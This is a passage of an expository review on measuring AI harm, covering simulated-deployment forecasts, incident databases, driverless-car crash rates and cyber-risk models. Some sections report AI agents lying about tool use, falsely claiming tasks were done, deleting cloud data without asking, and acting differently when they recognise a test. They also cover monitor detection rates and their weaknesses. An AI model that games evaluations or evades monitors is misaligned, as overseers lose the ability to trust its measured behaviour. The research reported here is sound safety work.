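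The GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5 in nine categories, and all nine were too low. A developer that used them to decide whether a model was safe enough would have underestimated the failure rate in those categories.

### Errors from the simulator and from the sample

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator doesn't behave like the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If A is the rate in that replay, then

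forecast / real rate = (A / real rate) × (forecast / A)

The first factor is the simulator's error, since the conversations are the right ones. The second is the error from using the previous model's conversations. Suppose the real rate is 20, A is 10 and the forecast is 15. The first error halves the rate and the second raises it by half, so the forecast is only 25% too low. The two errors also sometimes partly cancelled in the study.

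The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because repairing a simulator is easier than predicting how users will change.

OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulator's median error was a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. OpenAI also forecasts changes between models by comparing a simulation of each, so that any bias the simulations share cancels out.

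However, the repairs also prevented a fair check of earlier forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had published forecasts for that model, warning that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By the time real rates were available, OpenAI had changed the simulator too much to compare those rates with the forecasts. A developer could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old measurement software until the check is complete.

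The real rate also changes while a model is in use. In the median category, it varied more during one model's deployment than between models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions after release may explain some of this. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a sample spread over several months.

A developer also can't check a forecast for a model it never releases. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, for example, that OpenAI cancelled one model's planned October 2026 release after internal safety tests. A record of forecasts and outcomes therefore includes only models that the developer considered safe enough to release, and may provide little evidence of how well the method works on less safe ones.

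### New and rare misbehaviour

The third step, searching for unfamiliar misbehaviour, can find problems that fixed test sets don't cover. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues' automated search later found it in a simulation of that release, so OpenAI could have learned of it in advance. However, this is a single success, achieved in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

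For GPT-5.4, the search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. A behaviour that occurred in 1 of every 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The team concluded that no new misbehaviour was that common, but this relies on the search catching every misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times.

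Evidence from a similar detector suggests that this assumption is optimistic. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a monitor for misbehaviour by coding agents that caught 97.6% of cases in a set of 21 severe transcripts, but 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. When OpenAI removed the description of a category from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe. It still rated 95% of them at least one level below severe or higher, so reviewers could find most of them by also reading transcripts rated at that lower level.

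OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Researchers could deliberately sample riskier conversations and correct for the bias, but they would still miss failures that arise only when people use an ability that the old model didn't have.

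### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real deployment in 19 categories.

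The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to detect whether an update has halved a failure rate. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on public conversations correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations.

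Some categories depend on the model's reasoning, which the grader judges from the chain of thought the model writes before it answers. Companies rarely show the chain of thought to outsiders. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

For the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the average forecast error was about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for much of that average, since so few forecasts were off by more than a factor of 11. WildChat is a poor sample of agents' work, since about two-thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting.

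Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. Their ranking was almost the same as the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes situations in which a model might deceive or resist oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.97. Ordinary chats may therefore provide some evidence about dangerous behaviour. But ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may also largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, severe failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

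### Simulating the work of coding agents

Simulating an agent is harder because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

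To check realism, they showed a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with none of this help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. For a perfect simulation, the rate would be 50%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. These counts do not measure how often Astra misbehaves for outside customers, whose tasks are different, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way.

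### Models that recognize a test

Most tests before release are recognizable as tests, and a model that recognizes one may behave differently than it does in use. In the first of three measurements of this evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labeled between 98.9% and 100% of standard test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. By this measure, the simulated conversations looked almost exactly like real use.

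These figures show that standard tests are easy to distinguish from real use, but the model may not have noticed it was being tested while it was working. A different copy of the model made the judgement afterwards from the whole transcript, relying largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

The other two measures come from the model's chain of thought. In tests of alignment, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the kind of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations. But the two chain-of-thought measures miss any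 awareness that the model doesn't write down.

Real use can also make a model suspicious. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives two examples, a tool that returns an error and a file that has changed since the model last read it. Both happen in real and simulated work, and an agent might do something harmful in either situation.

Researchers know less about how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour than about how common it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the experiments so far. When researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Adding or removing sentences about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it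 took covert actions. Models that mention the test also often behave more safely, though this is only a correlation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that in openly available models, the ability to detect a test can diverge substantially from any change in behaviour. A high detection rate is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but researchers can't use it to correct the result.

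Tests can understate or overstate the failure rate in deployment. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, which can lower the measured failure rate without any change in real use. It may also be careless because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside systems and often considered that those systems might be simulated. The institute could not yet say how much this influenced the attacks.

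Models' awareness of being tested is also growing in the simulations designed to avoid it. In the coding tasks above, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The comparison is not exact because several models produced the original work. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism check, in which the judge took the simulated run for a real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may notice things that Sol doesn't. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags when every task in which either model mentioned a test was excluded, which makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement.

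Apollo Research, an outside group, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of being evaluated and so little time for testing, a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported even more signs of this awareness in the next version it released, GPT-6.2 Astra.

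### From labelled replies to harm

The "real rate" in these studies is the share of real replies that an AI grader labeled. Because the same grader produces the forecast, its mistakes can affect both numbers, so a forecast can match the real rate when both are wrong. In one test of GPT-5.5, apparent failures on hate speech turned out to be requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

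As in red teaming, false alarms can make up much of a low rate. GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 50,000 would account for 2 of the 3.7. The grader could also miss dishonest replies if future models reveal less in their reasoning.

Even a reply correctly labelled as unsafe is only an intermediate effect. At 3.7 per 100,000, a billion replies would include 37,000 with unsafe content about self-harm. Some would go to novelists or people testing the chatbot, and others to people in danger. Williams and colleagues validated the link between a test and the model's behaviour in use, but they did not follow users to measure whether that behaviour led to injury.

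## Incident counts and harm per unit of exposure

A developer can forecast how often a model will give unsafe answers and still not know whether anyone gets hurt. To find out, researchers count harmful events, such as deaths, crashes, scams and data breaches, mostly from news reports or from filings that the law requires. These counts are closer to the outcome than any test score. They are still proxies, because an event adds to the count only if someone notices it and it reaches a database:

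recorded incidents = E × h × r

E is exposure, such as conversations or miles driven, h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and r is the share of those events that are recorded in the database. E × h corresponds to N × a × p × q in the expected-harm product. The table shows figures for an invented AI product over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (E) | 10 million | 40 million |
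| Harmful events per million uses (h) | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful events (E × h) | 200 | 400 |
| Share recorded (r) | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 40 |

The count quadruples although each use has become half as dangerous. Total harm doubles, because use has grown by more than the harm per use has fallen. If journalists had lost interest instead, and r had fallen to 2.5%, the database would contain 10 incidents in both years. Someone deciding whether to use the product needs to know h, and a health service planning for casualties needs to know E × h, but neither figure can be worked out from the count alone.

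### How an event reaches a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident's path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize that AI played a part, and a record has to survive. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

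If 70% of events passed each of the six filters, 12% would pass all six, compared with 26% if 80% passed each one. This modest increase in the pass rate would more than double the incident count even if harm didn't change.

The filters also let through some kinds of harm much more easily than others. A fatal crash involving a driverless car in the United States is almost certain to make the news. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

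### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit reports and on human editors to check them. Their checks make the records more reliable but slower to appear, and the coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 AIID incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. When Mengesha's group wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors, so the annual count depends partly on how active a small group of people is.

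The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news in several languages and uses AI models to classify the results. Mengesha and colleagues give its total as 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident). According to Stanford HAI, monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The monitor misses harms that no news outlet covered, and it can count others more than once. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may appear as a new incident.

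MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses AI models to sort the AIID's reports by type and severity, so it provides no independent count and has the same gaps in coverage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several AI models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. A trend in severity based on these ratings would be even less certain than a trend in the count.

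An AI Index survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey, shows a more mixed trend than the news does. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Companies may not notice or admit all their incidents, but their answers don't depend on what journalists cover.

Mandatory reporting would raise r and make it more stable, but Mengesha and colleagues find the existing laws narrow. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

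### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha's group proposes a method for working with such data. An analyst starts by writing a question that specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event to count, and the period. For driverless cars, the question might be how many crashes causing injury or damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a year. The question defines the quantity to be estimated, which people usually leave unstated when they report raw counts.

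The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources, such as a survey and a company's usage figures.
- Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is to abstain, which the method requires when the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

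A conclusion gets the confidence level of the weaker estimate it relies on. Incident databases are used mainly to set a minimum for total harm, which can't be lower than the harm already recorded.

If H is total harm and E is exposure, the change in harm per unit of exposure from period 1 to period 2 is

(H₂ / H₁) / (E₂ / E₁)

The direction of this change and the direction of exposure together give one of four trajectories.

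| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

A constant bias cancels in a ratio. If a database catches 5% of events in both years, H₂ / H₁ is correct even though both counts are 20 times too low. But if r changes between the years, the ratio is wrong. In the invented example above, an analyst who used the recorded incidents as H would find that harm and exposure had both grown fourfold and conclude that harm per use hadn't changed, when it had halved.

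The labels also don't show how large a harm is. Harms labelled "mitigating" or "receding" can both be large, and a "mitigating" harm can still be growing.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study estimates how many times a year the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users seek support over them, and compares 2024 with 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues first had an AI model search the AIID. The model found two matching incidents in 2024, both suicides, and 12 in 2025. Because one report can describe many cases of harm, the model also estimated how many cases each incident represented. These estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

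Six of the 12 incidents in 2025 concerned individuals, and three were safety tests of chatbots. The other three were composite reports about a general pattern, and two of these account for almost all of the total. One assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The other was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures exposure, not harm. A single misclassified report can therefore raise the supposed minimum by thousands.

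The OECD monitor had the same problem on a smaller scale. It had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite reports and duplicates by hand, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Because there were so few usable incidents, the researchers estimated both quantities from company data (tier 2). They combined ChatGPT's user numbers with its share of web traffic and its share of US users to estimate the weekly US users of all chatbots, which came to about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that OpenAI's weekly figure for ChatGPT, 0.15% of users, applied to every chatbot. Exposure came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

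They used OpenAI's test results to estimate what share of these conversations went wrong. The share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these shares by exposure gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure 3-fold, so harm per conversation fell by a little under half. The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", even though total harm rose.

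The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI's tests use unusually difficult conversations. The fall in harm per conversation is more believable, but it is based entirely on applying OpenAI's own test results to the whole market. OpenAI's share of users had dropped to around 60% by the end of the period. If the other 40% of the market had started at the same failure rate and not improved, the overall rate in the last months of 2025 would have been about 29% instead of 8%. The "harm" counted here is what chatbots wrote, which is only an intermediate effect.

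On the paper's own assumptions, weekly harm rose and then fell back to roughly where it began, although the annual totals show only a rise. Those assumptions imply that about 31,000 conversations a week went wrong in January 2024 (60% of 51,000), compared with about 29,000 in December 2025 (8% of 365,000). Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

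### Deciding when to abstain

To allow for error, the researchers treat each of the four estimates as a range. In the chatbot case, they judged that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. These ranges imply about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell by at least 5%, and a 14% chance that it rose by at least 5%. The researchers count only the difference between these chances, about 68%, as evidence for any trajectory, and label the rest "unclassifiable". The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

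The inputs are rough judgements, too imprecise to justify the decimals. The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is exposure multiplied by a failure rate. An error in the number of users would therefore change both by the same proportion and leave harm per conversation unchanged.

The data can't support even a rough answer to some questions. Another case study examines how many people US police wrongly arrest each year because of a mistaken face-recognition match. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten cases through 2024, while seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023. State and local police run most searches, and nobody has a full count of theirs. The case study leaves the trend unclassified, which shows regulators where they need data and avoids presenting a handful of lawsuits as a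 measure of risk.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars have much better exposure data, because a company knows how far its cars have driven. Earlier safety figures relied on disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an online summary, Waymo's reports from 2017 and 2018 included disengagement data, and quantitative comparisons of crash rates began in 2023.

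A disengagement is an intermediate effect, and how often it happens depends on how cautious the test driver is and how difficult the streets are. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Once the cars run without a test driver, there are no driver takeovers to count.

Even a crash count with a good denominator can mislead if the reporting rules change. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, over an estimated 57 million and 187 million miles. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and they gave a 91% weight to "mitigating". However, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that the federal road safety regulator changed its reporting rules in June 2025. Companies had previously reported almost any physical contact, but afterwards they could leave out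 many minor ones.

At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, 740 more than companies filed. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the earlier crashes they studied were too minor for most people to report to the police. A higher reporting threshold for half the year could therefore explain much of the apparent improvement. In terms of the product, r fell and the change was attributed to h.

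### The comparison with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that weren't crashes, that happened off public roads, or that happened while a person was driving. For each remaining crash, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

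Counting only the more serious crashes reversed the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo reported 372 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. These rates aren't comparable, because Waymo had to report even scrapes and people don't report about half of their crashes. Only 64 of Waymo's crashes were serious enough to include, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

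*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) has the newest peer-reviewed figures. Over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, it found significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments than the human benchmarks. Injury crashes at intersections fell the most, by 96% (95% interval 87% to 99%). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the reduction for all injury crashes as 79%. Waymo's website extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and reports 82% fewer injury crashes.

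The two groups agree closely on the percentage, but not on the rates behind it.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Teoh's group left out injury crashes that it judged too minor for most people to report to the police, and used police-recorded human crashes without adjusting for unreported ones. Waymo includes those minor crashes, and raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes and for its cars driving more in the riskier parts of each city. For San Francisco, the human rate is 1.27 in the Teoh analysis and 6.71 in Waymo's. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises a rate by only about half, so most of the gap must come from other choices, such as which streets to include. The two methods give a similar overall result,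 which is reassuring given how different they are, but the figure for a single city depends heavily on the method.

Streetsblog USA (2026) criticizes the benchmark, calling the average human driver far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would probably show a smaller advantage. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi may want that comparison, while a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may be more interested in the average.

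Waymo's cars also often drive empty. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. Part of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people to injure. That is a real benefit, unless the extra traffic from empty cars cancels it out.

The evidence for fewer deaths is far weaker than the evidence for fewer injuries. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so about one would be expected in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but by the rule of three the upper bound on its rate is 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

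The results also apply only to Waymo. Its former competitor Cruise had 41 comparable driverless crashes, but nobody outside Cruise can calculate whether its cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does so in enough detail. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month and location, partly because reading every crash description will become impractical as fleets grow.

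### Attributing harm to AI

When a driverless car crashes, the AI system's involvement is clear, even if another driver was at fault. It can be unclear in cases of deliberate misuse, where an analyst has to establish whether the attacker used AI and, if so, whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

Estimates of how much fraud involves AI depend heavily on the rule for attribution. Mengesha and colleagues report that the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. About 4,400 of them (6%) mentioned AI, which is probably an undercount because victims may not know that a voice or video was fake. Attributing complaints by type of scam instead could put the share at 85%, the proportion that involved a type of cryptocurrency scam the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Neither figure shows how many victims would have lost money without AI.

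The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 presents the same difficulty. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a statement of 24 November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving automated attack tools. It said that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave the typical attacker no new capability, and that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness.

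The NCSC sees evidence from real investigations, so it is well placed to know whether attacks have risen. But a statement that they have risen markedly doesn't give a rate, and it doesn't separate additional attacks from those that would have happened anyway but now use AI.

Japan has incident counts but weaker attribution. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 303 reports of unauthorized access in September and 830 from 1 to 16 October, a rise from about 10 a day to 52. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number is probably higher. The total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

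Changes in reporting habits may explain part of the rise in reports, but the rise is so steep that they are unlikely to explain all of it. Companies that read about breaches elsewhere may check their own systems and find old breaches. If ten companies use the same compromised supplier, a single attack could also add ten reports to the count. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a rise in breaches through outside suppliers.

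*Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* says only that AI "may be contributing". At September's rate, the regulator would have received about 160 reports in those 16 days, so there were roughly 670 extra. Suppose attackers used AI in 600 of the 830 breaches but would have succeeded without it in 200 of those. AI would then have caused 400 breaches, fewer than the 600 that involved AI or the 670 above September's rate. The 600 and 200 are invented, and nobody has published real figures to replace them.

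An earlier attempt to classify the trend for large financial firms also failed. Mengesha and colleagues used breach data from the telecoms company Verizon for the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025. Breaches at financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300, but those known to be at large firms fell from 117 to 50. They attributed most of that fall to noise and to changes in which organizations supply data to Verizon. Nearly every recorded incident at a large firm was a successful breach, which suggests firms dealt with failed attacks privately.

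Failed attacks matter because they are part of the exposure. If AI mainly makes attacks easier to launch, as the NCSC's account implies, its largest effect may be to increase the number of attempts. Attackers don't announce their attempts and targets seldom report the ones they stop, so analysts can't tell whether breaches are rising because there are more attacks or because each attack is more likely to succeed. Mengesha's group abstained for this reason, but suggested that authorities that receive breach reports directly from financial firms may already have enough data to do better.

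## Combining measures into an estimate of risk

Mengesha's group declined to estimate a trend when nobody could count the attempted attacks. The alternative is to estimate the missing numbers, state how uncertain they are, and combine them with the measured ones in a risk model. Touzet and colleagues divide this work into scenario building, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood to each step and a severity to the harm.

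### A model of ransomware attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models at the research organization SaferAI. Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method. In one, criminals break into small companies through software exposed to the internet, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The model for each scenario has four factors:

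expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors together give the number of attempts, which is N × a in the expected-harm product. The model assumes that attackers can always get the AI's help, so p is 1.

The researchers use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, to break an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it. They then multiply the steps' probabilities to estimate the chance of success. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 10% of the time. The average for any one step is 50%, and multiplying five of these averages gives a 3% chance of success. The true rate is about 30%, because the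 attackers who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Touzet's group found that published risk estimates tend to overlook this kind of dependence between steps.

### From a benchmark score to one step

Nobody has measured how a benchmark score relates to the success of real attacks, so the researchers ask experts. An earlier pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, shows how this works for one step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of completing this step without AI.

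The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers picked five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest exercise an AI model could solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The experts discussed their answers and revised them. The resulting estimates convert the hardest exercise a model can solve into a probability for the malware step.

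The experts estimated a 30–35% chance with the models of early 2025 and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If nothing else in the scenario changed, such a model would multiply the expected loss by 1.6 to 2.6.

Much of that range comes from a disagreement between two discussion groups. On the fourth exercise, three experts in one group settled on 55% or 60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The second thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles and that real malware development is much messier. Measuring the benchmark score more precisely would not resolve this disagreement, and the researchers recommend uplift trials instead. The sample was also tiny, because only seven experts finished and the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood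 the question.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

For the ransomware scenario, nine experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. A computer fits a probability distribution to each answer. It then picks one expert, draws a random value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times (Monte Carlo simulation) gives a range of yearly losses. Each run uses only one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them. Mixing experts would hide this and make the total look more certain than it is.

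The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each human expert, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts for the other eight scenarios. They could compare the two methods only on the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

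In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses. In the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies, they reduced them. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly to how the model handles ranges. For quantities, it uses a curve whose mean is

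mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 100 attacks a year, with a range from 50 to 1,000 and a mean of 242. With AI, the simulated expert raises the best guess to 120 but narrows the range to 80–200, which gives a mean of 127. The mean falls by almost half even though the best guess rises by 20%. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the comparisons can help set priorities.

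### From refusal rates to exposure

Some links need less guesswork because researchers have data on what people ask AI systems to do. In an appendix to their benchmark survey, Yu and colleagues combine such data with refusal rates:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The table shows the result for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

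| | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on the benchmark | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Share of real requests | 5.93% | 0.79% |
| Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 requests | 1,032 | 121 |

The refusal rates are almost the same, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of 8.5. The paper's main text describes this as a tenfold difference between systems with similar scores, but the appendix shows that the difference is between categories of content.

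The differences between systems in the same data are smaller. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 84.7% of the benchmark's prompts and Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4%, but their totals for the four categories that Yu's group converted are 1,162 harmful answers per 100,000 requests for Sonnet and 2,000 for Opus, 1.7 times as many. The small version of Llama 3 refused only 70.9% of all prompts, but its total of 1,368 is lower than Opus's because it refused more of the sexual requests that are common in real use. Two systems with identical refusal rates could still differ tenfold in harmful answers per user if one received ten times as many harmful requests per user, as a general chatbot might compared with an accounting assistant.

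These frequencies are rough. WildChat's users are not typical, and a model may refuse real requests more or less often than it refuses the benchmark's prompts, most of which an AI model wrote. The calculation also gives an explicit story the same weight as a plan for an attack.

### From failures to dollars

Yu's group adds severity in a second example, which estimates what copyright violations might cost a chatbot company with 1,000 daily users who each send 10 requests a day.

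| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
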